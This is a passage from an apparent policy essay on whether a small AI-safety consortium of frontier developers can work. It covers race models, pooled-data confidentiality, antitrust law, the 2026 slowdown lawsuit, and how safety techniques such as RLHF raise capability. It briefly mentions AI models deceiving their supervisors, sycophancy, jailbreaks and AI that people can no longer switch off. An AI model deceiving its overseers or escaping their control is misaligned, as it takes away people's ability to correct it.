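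A small group may also hold more of what the project needs. *The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium*, a review of the drug project, explains that many different companies held the patents on safety markers, so the consortium's sixteen members had to join together partly to clear the rights. Fewer companies know how frontier models behave, and three developers could contribute a large part of that knowledge.

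When there are only a few rivals, they can also watch each other closely. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that choose how fast to develop their technology while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If this risk is low, they race. If it is high, the leader pauses to let safety knowledge catch up, and at intermediate levels either outcome can last. Restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide its progress for a while, because it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. The model shows that self-interest can sometimes sustain restraint without a regulator. However, it is about the speed of development and has only two firms, so it can't show that three firms cooperate better than sixteen.

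After the accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators created and paid for a body that evaluates their plants and shares the results among them. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) uses the industry to illustrate a shared downside, where one company's failure damages trust in all of them. AI developers probably share a downside of this kind, and with so few of them, the public would find it hard to distinguish the company responsible for a disaster from the rest.

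### The case against

Frontier developers sell similar products to the same customers, so one firm's gain directly affects its rivals. If one of three equal firms wins a customer from a rival, each of the other two has a one in two chance of being the firm that lost the customer. With sixteen equal firms, the chance is one in fifteen. A joint project that helps every member equally doesn't change their ranking, but a leader that teaches the others gives up part of its lead.

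Competition can also reduce the safety work each firm does alone. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) explains that when a company cuts its safety spending to move faster, it improves its own expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut as well.

A small group can also collapse when one member leaves. The invented drug firm in the participation test expects to gain $18 million from a $40 million project, and has $3 million of other costs besides its share. With sixteen members, its share is $2.5 million, and one departure raises that by less than $0.2 million. With three members, its share is $13.3 million, so it still joins, at a total cost of $16.3 million. But if one of the three leaves, the share rises to $20 million and the other two leave too.

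The firm's expected gain was only $6.1 million when regulatory credit was discounted for delay and possible failure. At that level, the $40 million project would need at least thirteen members, and three firms could afford only a project costing about $9 million.

Frontier developers have enough money that a $40 million bill would seldom determine whether they cooperate. When a developer leaves, the loss of its engineers and of access to a model that nobody else can test does more damage than the loss of its funding. The kidney project had the same weakness, even with sixteen members. If either Merck or Novartis had left, only the FDA's own small studies would have remained to check the other company's results.

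### When joint research increases effort

Even a stable group may do less research together than its members would separately, since joint work removes duplication and some of the pressure to get ahead. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) shows when this happens in a simple two-firm case.

Two firms sell the same product at a price of a − bQ, where Q is their total output. Each first chooses an amount of research, x, and then how much to produce. Research lowers the cost of each unit, and part of the benefit spills over to the rival, so firm 1's unit cost is A − x₁ − βx₂. The spillover β runs from 0, where the rival learns nothing, to 1, where it benefits as much as the firm that did the work. Research costs γx²/2, so each extra unit of research costs more than the last.

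If the firms choose their research separately, each does

x = (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)].

If they choose it together to maximise their joint profit, but still compete in sales, each does

x = (a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²].

Firms do more research when they decide together than when they decide alone if 1 + β exceeds 2 − β, that is, if β is above 0.5. One firm's research lowers its rival's costs but also makes the firm a tougher competitor. When β is above 0.5, the rival gains on balance. A firm that decides alone ignores that gain and does too little research, while firms that decide together take it into account. When β is below 0.5, the rival loses on balance, so firms that decide together do less research than they would alone.

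With a − A = 9, b = 1, γ = 2 and a spillover of 0.8, each firm does 1.6 units of research if the firms decide separately and 2.8 if they decide jointly. If the spillover is only 0.2, each firm does less research under a joint decision (1.4 units) than under separate ones (2.4).

Kidney markers were a high-spillover case, because any firm could use them after qualification. A published AI evaluation is similar. In an erratum, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) add that precompetitive research generally spills over more than applied development does, and that the agreement itself can increase spillovers by making members share what they find. They also report that later work extended their results to a wide class of markets, so the assumption of two firms is less of a limitation. The result is much less encouraging for methods that developers can keep secret, because rivals that plan such research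 together without sharing it fully may agree to do less of it.

A more important assumption for AI safety is that firms in this model earn money from every improvement, because research makes their product cheaper to produce. Suppose a safety project costs $10 million and is worth $2 million to each of three developers and $100 million to the public. No developer would pay for it alone, and all three wouldn't pay for it together, because they would gain only $6 million. Joint planning makes the members consider their effects on each other, but not on the public. A grant of slightly more than $4 million would change their joint decision.

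The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same gap between private and public benefit, giving the example of AI-generated intimate images made without the victim's consent. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that competition should still lead firms to prevent many ordinary accidents, because safety is hard to separate from product quality. However, it finds that firms neglect forward-looking research on catastrophic risks. If developers alone choose a consortium's projects, they will probably prefer to study failures that annoy their customers rather than failures that endanger other people.

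### What rivals know about each other

Joint testing also reveals how far ahead each developer is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model in which this information can be dangerous. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

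A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The "enmity" e measures how much a team minds losing to a safe rival, and at e = 1 that loss is as bad for the team as a disaster.

The paper's formulas give these disaster risks for μ = 2 and e = 1. Setting μ = 2 means that the most capable team's head start can be worth twice as much as abandoning every precaution.

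| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, all choose the same level of safety. Once everyone's capability is public, a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. A leader who knows the gap is wide can take more care, but with these values that doesn't make up for the safety lost in close races. When enmity is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking, making every team's capability public can be safer than each team knowing only its own. Having no information is never less safe than either.

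This finding depends on the highest score always winning. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, gave the weaker of two competitors some chance of winning. Public knowledge was then less risky than private knowledge, except when a small lead made victory very likely. In both models, competitors choose their safety once and can't respond later. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond, which is why openness about capabilities helps them. Openness between real developers is therefore more likely to help if each has time to react before a rival gains a decisive lead.

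Some experimental evidence suggests that information about rank affects people's choices. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds, with the end uncertain after that. The paper reports that falling behind drove unsafe choices. Because the participants were individuals in a simplified game, this is only weak evidence about companies with boards and lawyers.

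Felstead argues for collaboration partly because enmity is dangerous and working together can reduce it. Armstrong and colleagues also recommend building trust and sharing technology. But enmity in their model is simply how bad it is to lose, and for a company much of that harm is commercial. Engineers who build a test together may come to trust each other without making their employers any less eager to win.

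In most of these models, having fewer competitors is safer. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves resources from safety to speed. In Gan's main example, two labs put 11 percent of their computing power into capability research, three put in 50 percent, and four reach the ceiling of 95 percent. Gan fitted the model so that three labs would choose 50 percent, so these figures are an illustration, not a forecast. If each new lab adds its own danger, the share that labs put into capability research can fall as the number of labs grows, but total risk still rose in the cases Gan calculated.

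This is a reason against splitting up the leading developers just to make a consortium larger. It doesn't mean that three AI developers compete less fiercely than sixteen drug firms, which aren't racing for a single prize.

### Subtracting your own data

A small membership also makes it hard to keep pooled data confidential. Suppose three developers each make 1,000 attempts to get their own unreleased model to deceive its supervisors, and the neutral convener publishes only the total, 90 successes. A developer whose model accounted for 20 knows that the other two had 70 between them. If one of those two has already published its figure of 25, the developer can work out that the other had 45.

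With two contributors, a member can subtract its own figure from the total to get its rival's exact figure. With sixteen, it gets only the sum for fifteen rivals, which reveals little about any one of them. The table's figures rest on the assumption that a member already knows the typical result and how widely results vary, and that its rivals' results are independent and follow a bell curve. For n contributors, learning the total then reduces the member's uncertainty about one rival, measured as a standard deviation, by a fraction equal to 1 − √(1 − 1/(n − 1)).

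| Contributors | What subtraction reveals | Reduction in uncertainty about one rival |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The rival's exact figure | 100% |
| 3 | The sum for two rivals | 29% |
| 5 | The sum for four rivals | 13% |
| 16 | The sum for fifteen rivals | 3% |

Having many firms in a consortium doesn't completely hide each one's results. If sixteen firms report a total of 480 and the total falls to 455 after one leaves, anyone can work out that the firm that left had reported 25, provided the others' results haven't changed. A firm that supplies most of the data is also easy to identify in a large total.

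The kidney project largely avoided this problem, even with few contributors, by testing well-known poisons. AI developers could likewise use retired models, or models they build together with planted faults. These may resemble the newest models less closely, but developers would have much less to hide.

### How to make a small consortium work

When a project needs data on unreleased models, the convener should keep the figures and publish only conclusions about the test. It could report that a test found the planted fault in at least nine models out of ten, but not that one member's model failed, because in a group of two the member whose model passed would know whose failed. The Critical Path Institute's president called its role "neutral ground", Zenopa reported. An AI convener would need stricter rules than that institute did, because its members could infer more from each number. It should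 also have its own staff run the most sensitive tests, an option the three companies are reportedly considering for their new authority.

Academic and government members can make the group larger without adding commercial rivals. If five university teams added comparable results to the three developers' total, the reduction in uncertainty would fall from 29 to 7 percent. This works only if the convener also keeps the universities' figures secret, because anyone could subtract published figures from the total. These members could also keep a project going after a developer left, as the FDA's laboratories could have done on a small scale, and they could argue for projects that mainly protect bystanders. Suitable government members may be hard to find. ETV Bharat reports that some in the industry doubt the existing federal testing centre has enough expertise or money.

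Smaller developers need a rule that lets them join. Fees could rise with revenue, and a firm with little data could contribute staff or test cases instead. According to Pink Sheet, the drug consortium's patent rule guaranteed access only to members. If three market leaders kept a test to themselves and regulators came to expect it, the test would become a barrier to other developers. An AI consortium should therefore license its tests on the same terms to members and non-members. Some firms will then use the tests without paying, but each extra user costs the consortium very little.

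The harm that outsiders do depends on what the members share. If Meta or a Chinese developer stays out, a shared evaluation works just as well on the members' models. A joint safeguard loses more, because someone blocked by the members' filters can switch to a model without them. Outsiders weaken joint restraint even more. Gan finds that when one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gets much less protection than it would from a common rule. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes a different problem, in which firms delay releasing their systems to learn from a rival's experience. If a consortium gave its incident reports to everyone for free, outsiders would have even more reason to wait and let the members take the risks.

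A market-entry requirement would reduce the damage that outsiders can do. OpenAI's 2019 paper cites European rules against lead solder in electronics. A manufacturer lost little by complying, because a rival that refused couldn't sell there. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed an American standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which most securities brokers must join by law. Compulsory membership would prevent one departure from ending a project, but it would need legislation that Meta would probably oppose. It also wouldn't apply to a foreign developer whose model people can download. For such developers, *The IAEA Solution* suggests a bargain in which a leading developer shares some discoveries and a trailing one agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. The bargain can work only when the gap between them is a certain size, so it is a poor basis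 for a permanent institution.

The drug model can still work for shared evaluations when there are few rivals. The kidney evidence came mainly from two companies. A careful choice of data, a strict convener and members from outside the industry can replace most of what a larger membership provided, and none of these costs much compared with a frontier developer's budget. The three planned founders are enough to start, as long as their agreement requires a departing member to leave behind the data and tools the others need to finish. A consortium for safeguards needs wider coverage, which its members can't get by agreement if important rivals refuse to join.

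## What competition law allows when the members lead the market

A strict convener and a binding exit clause can hold a small consortium together, but both depend on agreements among competitors, which can violate competition law (called antitrust law in the United States). Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. American courts treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing and limits on output, as illegal per se, which means they consider no justification. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits for competition against its harm.

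Courts normally judge joint research under the rule of reason, which takes the members' size into account. If sixteen drug firms settled on a poor kidney marker, other drug firms, universities and diagnostics companies could still develop a better one. But few outsiders would have models advanced enough to show what was wrong with a poor test for deception chosen by the three leading AI developers. Rivals that plan their research together may also agree to do less of it, as happens in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model when firms can keep their methods secret. In many industries a newcomer would then step in, but entering frontier AI takes enormous computing power.

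Regulators also worry about what the members learn from each other. The drug firms' work with old poisons revealed little about their plans, but engineers who test a rival's unreleased model can guess when it will go on sale. In a market with few sellers, that knowledge can lead firms to compete less, even without an agreement.

### The American research statute

Congress wrote the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* for joint research of this kind, building on a 1984 law. The Act covers experiments, tests of basic engineering techniques, and the collection and exchange of research information. Both a kidney marker project and a shared AI evaluation fit this definition. The Act sets no limit on market share, so three market leaders can use it as easily as sixteen drug firms.

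A court must judge covered research under the rule of reason and can't treat it as illegal per se. Someone who wins an antitrust case normally collects three times the actual loss, but members that have notified the government pay only the actual loss, plus interest and the winner's legal costs. To qualify, members must, within 90 days of signing a written agreement, tell the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) who they are and what they plan to do. The government publishes a short notice and keeps the rest of the filing confidential.

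The participation test shows why this can matter more to a small group. With three members, the invented firm expected to gain $18 million and lose $15.8 million, which leaves $2.2 million before legal risk. Suppose the firm estimates a 0.5 percent chance of being held liable for $200 million in actual losses. Under triple damages, the expected cost of that liability is $3 million, so the firm stays out. With notification, the expected cost is $1 million, so it joins. In a sixteen-member project, the firm would join either way because its share of the project's cost is much smaller.

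A founding agreement should stay within the limits of the Act's protection. The Act doesn't cover agreements that restrict what members produce or sell outside the venture, or exchanges of information about prices, sales or members' own production that aren't reasonably needed for the research. It also excludes terms that stop members doing other research or oblige them to share inventions made outside the venture, unless the terms are needed to protect confidential material. A consortium can safely require a departing member to leave behind tools built in the venture, but requiring it to hand over its older private tools would probably fall outside the Act. Covered research can still face an injunction, because the notification rule limits only damages.

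Few firms used the Act in its first fifteen years, according to the Federal Trade Commission's *Request for Views on Draft Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* (1999). Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that it will seldom help AI developers either, because their research moves too fast for formal contracts. That is a fair objection for an engineer who wants to warn a rival about a weakness discovered this morning, but it applies much less to a standing consortium, which needs a written agreement anyway.

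The Act also limits damages for organisations that write voluntary standards, but only if they offer openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and decisions by consensus. A body run by three companies for themselves would struggle to meet those conditions. Even if it did, the protection would cover only the organisation and its full-time staff. A developer whose engineer sits on the committee could still face triple damages if the standard broke the law and the developer stood to benefit. Developers are therefore safer doing the research as a notified venture and then offering the finished test to an established standards body.

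### Safe harbours that depend on numbers

A safe harbour protects conduct that meets stated conditions from a competition-law claim. In 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines with two weaker versions, called safety zones. The agencies promised not to challenge a project inside a zone except in extraordinary circumstances, but a private plaintiff could still sue. A project outside the zones wasn't presumed unlawful.

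The general safety zone applied if the venture and its members together held no more than 20 percent of each market the project might affect. In an example from the guidelines, published by the Justice Department, two firms with 6 percent each and a venture with 3 percent qualified because their combined share was 15 percent. With a third firm at 6 percent, the total rose to 21 percent and they no longer qualified.

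Whether a consortium stays within the safety zone's 20 percent limit depends on which market the agency measures. A kidney marker mainly affects the market for kidney tests, where drug firms sell little, so the sixteen firms could plausibly qualify. If an agency suspected that they were also coordinating over their drugs, it would count drug sales, and sixteen of the largest firms would together exceed 20 percent for many diseases. For an AI evaluation, the agency could likewise measure the market for evaluations or the market for AI models. The wider model market is the more plausible choice because tests on unreleased models reveal product plans. Three market leaders would then be far over the limit.

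The research zone applied regardless of market share. It required at least three independent research efforts outside the project, each with the assets and the incentive to do closely similar work. The drug project easily meets this requirement. If Google, Anthropic and OpenAI formed a consortium, Meta and xAI would remain outside, one fewer than required. A Chinese developer might count as the third. A non-profit tester such as METR might also count for evaluations, although testers depend on developers for access to unreleased models.

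An older rule of thumb for firms that shared data came from health care policy statements the agencies issued in the 1990s. At least five firms had to contribute to each published figure, none could supply more than 25 percent of it, the data had to be more than three months old, and a third party had to run the survey. The statements dealt with prices and wages, but JD Supra notes that many companies and trade associations relied on the agencies' safe harbours when sharing information. Sixteen equal contributors would meet the limits on number and share. Three AI developers would fail both, since each would supply a third of the data. The kidney submission would also have failed, because only three sites supplied the rat studies, but rat data doesn't help firms fix prices. Adding five university teams that each supplied as much data as a developer would bring an AI project to eight contributors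 with 12.5 percent each, within both limits.

European law has a block exemption that removes qualifying research agreements from the general ban on restraints of competition. For rivals, the limit is a combined market share of 25 percent. Above that limit, an agreement isn't automatically illegal, but its members have to justify it on its own merits. The exemption raises the same question about which market to measure. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) has asked the American agencies to copy the 25 percent limit and to add a two-year grace period based on the European one.

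| Tool | Main condition | Sixteen drug firms, kidney marker | Three AI developers, shared evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| US research Act, in force | Covered research; notice within 90 days for single damages | Qualifies | Qualifies |
| General safety zone, withdrawn 2024 | At most 20% of each affected market | Inside if the market is kidney tests | Outside if the market is AI models |
| Research safety zone, withdrawn 2024 | Three similar efforts outside | Inside | Depends on who counts |
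| Data-sharing rule of thumb, withdrawn 2023 | Five contributors, none above 25% | Inside with sixteen equal contributors | Outside |
| EU research block exemption, in force | At most 25% combined share for rivals | Inside if the market is kidney tests | Outside if the market is AI models |

The agencies withdrew the health-care statements in 2023 and the 2000 guidelines in December 2024. The Justice Department (2024) said the 2000 guidelines relied on outdated methods, ignored technologies such as AI, and risked creating safe harbours with no basis in the statutes. The FTC's three Democrats voted to withdraw them and its two Republicans voted against. Both industries lost the safety zones, but the loss matters more to AI developers, who would be setting up new projects without them.

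An AI consortium whose members lead the market therefore loses some presumptions in its favour, but market leadership does not make its research unlawful. The consortium can still use the one legal tool that the US Congress wrote for joint research.

### Shared tests and shared pauses

The law is much stricter about agreements on output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) centers on a scheme in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a danger test and other developers pause similar models. If each developer decides alone, under public pressure, the legal risk is low because there is no agreement. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the scheme is easier to defend, but one firm's failed test still halts another firm's product. A formal pact among the developers could be illegal per se.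 Features that would make a pause credible, such as verification and penalties, would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

A safety motive may not make an agreement between competitors lawful. In a case that reached the US Supreme Court in 1978, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient toward a monitored pause in AI, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from the developers, but developers can't count on that.

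Some projects that look purely technical can involve both joint research and an agreement on output. Suppose three developers build a test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks and publish the method. This is joint research as long as each developer decides for itself what to do about a bad score. But if they agree that none of them will release a model that scores above a certain level, they have agreed on output. According to Just Security, developers could face the same problem if they agreed with each other to give the government more than 30 days with their unreleased models.

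This limit is serious because much of a test's value for safety lies in the pass mark. But the drug consortium faced it too. Its members never agreed among themselves which drugs to withhold, because the FDA decided that. An AI consortium can likewise build the test and let a government, a large buyer or a licensed verifier set the pass mark. Felstead argues that the antitrust problem would largely disappear if a statute required developers to stop at a certain threshold, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy.

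### The dispute of 2026

In February 2026 the two agencies asked the public whether they should replace the withdrawn guidelines. They asked about information and data sharing and about new technologies, with comments due by April 24 (Justice Department, 2026). FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who had voted against the withdrawal, said it had left millions of businesses "in the dark". The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Comments on Revised Competitor Collaboration Guidelines* (2026) urged the agencies to keep the main themes of the 2000 text in any new version. Just Security reports that RAND, the Mercatus Center and several other groups asked for guidance specifically on AI safety or security.

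Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, went further in July with the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which also had sponsors from both parties in the House. It would protect developers that share information or help each other to counter listed dangers. These include chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, serious risks to critical infrastructure, AI that people can no longer oversee or switch off, and theft by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. Theft includes distillation, in which a rival trains its model on a better model's outputs.

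The bill would also protect joint delays in developing or releasing a model, which the 1993 Act does not. In return, a developer would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only to reduce a listed risk. Developers would have to notify the Justice Department before any coordinated delay, and the department could still ask a court to stop it. The Just Security article is an informed account by supporters of the bill, who had developed an earlier proposal on the subject and whose organisation, the Law Reform Institute, advised the sponsors.

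Part of this effort moved to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reported that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October. Congress had still not settled the final text at the start of December, when Lau and colleagues described a push to add limits on chip exports. No exemption had become law through the bill, and a developer should not plan on one.

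The argument became public on September 12, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for frontier developers to slow down together. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, he wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and mentioned government mediation or antitrust waivers as ways to allow them. Two days later, Sam Altman said OpenAI didn't intend to wait for an exemption or new legislation. OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

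Officials were unenthusiastic about an exemption but open to joint safety work. Ferguson said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leaders from competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust work, suggested that existing law could accommodate coordination on safety and offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern. He pointed to a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies about sharing technical details of cyberattacks. The agencies kept that statement in force when they withdrew the 2000 guidelines. Two former officials known for strict enforcement, Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, also rejected an exemption. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, Kanter said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security.

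On September 18 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (called xAI in earlier sections) in a federal court in California. In Buist v. Anthropic, they allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they seek triple damages and an injunction. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint is based on executives' public statements and press reports, and that the plaintiffs don't claim the safety concerns are fake. They argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew the legal risk, and that their decision to go ahead without one shows intent.

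This complaint contains only allegations, and it targets a slowdown, the kind of coordination the law treats most harshly. It still raises L for joint testing. Lawyers who read it will notice that publicly asking for permission can become part of the case against a client, and that federal guidance wouldn't have stopped the plaintiffs. Federal agencies can promise only that they won't sue themselves. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can still sue, although courts may find official guidance persuasive.

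Fear of such cases has probably prevented some useful work. Just Security reports that the head of the Frontier Model Forum told Congress its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 under the same law. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) points out that they used publicly released models and suggests that fear of regulators may be why. Commercial secrecy would explain the choice just as well. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller) argues that existing law leaves developers more room than the debate over a waiver suggests.

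The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of AI. Most opposed a formal exemption, and many wanted guidance or quick answers from the agencies. The panel was small and hand-picked, but its view is close to Woodward's and seems right for shared evaluations. An exemption would matter mainly for joint delays, which the drug consortium model never included.

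### Smaller firms and the fear of entrenchment

Critics fear that market leaders will use safety as a pretext to keep competitors out. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". PYMNTS reports that some lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies worry that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers. One of the Chamber's experts recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

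A joint test could shut out smaller rivals without anyone mentioning them. Suppose the members design an evaluation that costs $5 million in computing to run, and regulators or large buyers come to require it. The members can easily afford that, but a developer with $20 million in revenue can't. The test might also suit models that only the members sell. A smaller developer could then argue that its biggest rivals had agreed on a rule that excluded it, and the members' good motives would be a weak defense if a cheaper test would have worked as well. Similarly, the 2000 guidelines did not count benefits that firms could have achieved by practical and much less restrictive means.

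Supporters of the Banks–Schiff bill reply that small developers suffer most from the present uncertainty. These firms can't spare lawyers to examine every exchange, and no start-up belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. The bill would protect companies of every size, which answers the complaint that only large companies would be allowed to cooperate, but small firms also need access to what the large ones build. Congress could secure that access by making any future exemption conditional on open licensing. ICLE similarly asks for favourable treatment for safety-standards work that remains open and non-discriminatory.

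### How to lower the legal risk

A consortium can do a lot to protect itself under present law. It should sign a written agreement, describe its research broadly enough to cover foreseeable projects, and notify the agencies within 90 days of signing. It must notify them again within 90 days of any change in membership. If a three-member consortium forgets to report one departure, all its members could lose their protection.

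The members can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter saying how it regards a particular plan. These letters often take months, which is too slow for an emergency. Before it runs the first test, the consortium should ask about its standing rules on what data members send, who sees it, and which results the convener publishes. A letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs, but it would make the project look much less like a secret pact. Woodward's offer of a meeting is a good reason to request one of these letters.

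Open membership helps with the charge of exclusion, but each developer that joins raises the group's market share and leaves one fewer independent effort outside, so a wider consortium would look worse under the old numerical thresholds. Offering non-members equal licensing terms reduces this problem, and so does leaving each member free to build competing safety tests. The members should also keep the tests cheap to run, or offer smaller developers a cheaper version that gives comparable results.

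The agreement should state that each member decides alone when to train, release or withdraw a model. Members should not discuss release dates, prices, customers or computing budgets. One developer's engineers shouldn't see another's unreleased model unless the research requires it. Executives who want to argue publicly for the industry to slow down should do so outside the consortium, because the Buist complaint shows how easily a plaintiff can connect public statements with private meetings.

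An antitrust lawyer should approve the agenda, attend meetings where rivals exchange results, and stop any conversation that turns to release plans. Because this process would be too slow for urgent warnings, the lawyer should also approve in advance a short list of technical facts, such as the details of a newly found weakness, that engineers may send to the convener at once. A frontier developer can easily afford these precautions. If a developer has a favourable letter from the Justice Department and still won't send routine test results to the convener, the reason is probably something other than competition law.

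## When a safety technique also improves a rival's product

A developer with no legal worries may still refuse to share its work because rivals could use it to sell better models. The drug firms took less of a risk. Merck can use a kidney marker to test whether one of its molecules harms the kidney, and can teach Novartis to run the same test without showing it the molecule. Even if Novartis saw the molecule, a patent would normally stop it from selling Merck's drug. An AI safety technique, however, may change the model that the developer sells, and a patent is unlikely to protect the technique.

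### Patents and trade secrets

A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to an invention for about twenty years in return for publishing how it works. Patents suit drugs because anyone can analyse a rival's pill and find the patented molecule in it. AI developers protect training methods mostly by keeping them secret. Trade secret law covers theft, but it doesn't stop a rival from using the same idea if they work it out independently. A developer could patent a training method instead, but it would be hard to prove that a rival had used it, because the method leaves few traces in the finished model. The developer's real advantage is therefore its head start, which it loses by sharing the method.

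A shared marker also helps rivals, since a firm that drops a failing drug a year sooner can spend the money on a better one. In the participation test, this help is S, the advantage passed to rivals, which the invented drug firm estimated at $2 million. It is small partly because kidney injury causes less than a tenth of drug failures, according to figures from Connor and colleagues. Also, a chemist can't work out how to make a safer molecule just from knowing that one is toxic.

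For a frontier developer, S can be much larger. Suppose a developer sells $20 billion of services a year and keeps half of each extra dollar after running costs. If a shared technique moved 0.2 percent of those sales to rivals, the developer would lose $20 million a year, more than the $18 million the hypothetical drug firm expected to gain from its whole project. Techniques rivals share in return could offset this loss, but only if they are about as good as the developer's own, which a leading developer can't expect.

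### How safety work becomes product work

The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI applied it to GPT-3, which often invented facts, wrote toxic text or ignored instructions. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's outputs. OpenAI trained a second model to predict the rankings, then trained GPT-3 to produce answers that the second model scored highly.

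In tasks where the answer should have come from a supplied text, the resulting models invented information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. They were also much better products. The contractors preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest version, this stage of training took less than 2 percent of the computing used to train GPT-3.

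Scores fell on some public tests, including reading comprehension and translation, although OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training. Ouyang and colleagues call such losses an "alignment tax" and argue that developers may not adopt a safety method that carries a high one. That is a good reason to look for methods with a low tax, but it creates a problem for a consortium because developers are often most reluctant to let rivals have the methods they most want to use.

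*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites RLHF as a technique with "capability externalities", meaning that it improves a model's performance as well as its safety. The paper distinguishes the risk that joint work makes everyone's AI more capable from the risk that it helps a rival catch up. The paper is about states, but a company that leads its market faces the second risk too.

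In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared the scores of 26 chat models to find out how often safety and capability overlap. They combined twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, using the single dimension along which the models differed most, which accounted for 71 percent of the variation in the test results. They then measured how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100 percent means the rankings are the same, zero means they are unrelated, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

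| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | It avoids American stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists prompts designed to get round its safeguards | −31.4% |
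| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| Biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, so the top three benchmarks in the table are hard to tell apart from capability tests. Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely correlated with capability.

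These comparisons suggest that a developer can raise its TruthfulQA score simply by building a more capable model. If a consortium judged its projects by such a benchmark, it could end up paying for its members' ordinary product development. The comparisons are between different models, however, so they don't prove that a technique that raises the score will also make a model more capable.

The correlation also depends on how the scoring works. Ren and colleagues tested two measures of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and found that one had a 95.5 percent correlation with plain accuracy and the other only 20.1 percent. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for R-Judge, a benchmark that asks a model to spot unsafe behaviour in records of what AI agents did. Scores had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a broad test of academic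 knowledge, when they gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records, but 0.16 when they counted only the safe records the model recognised.

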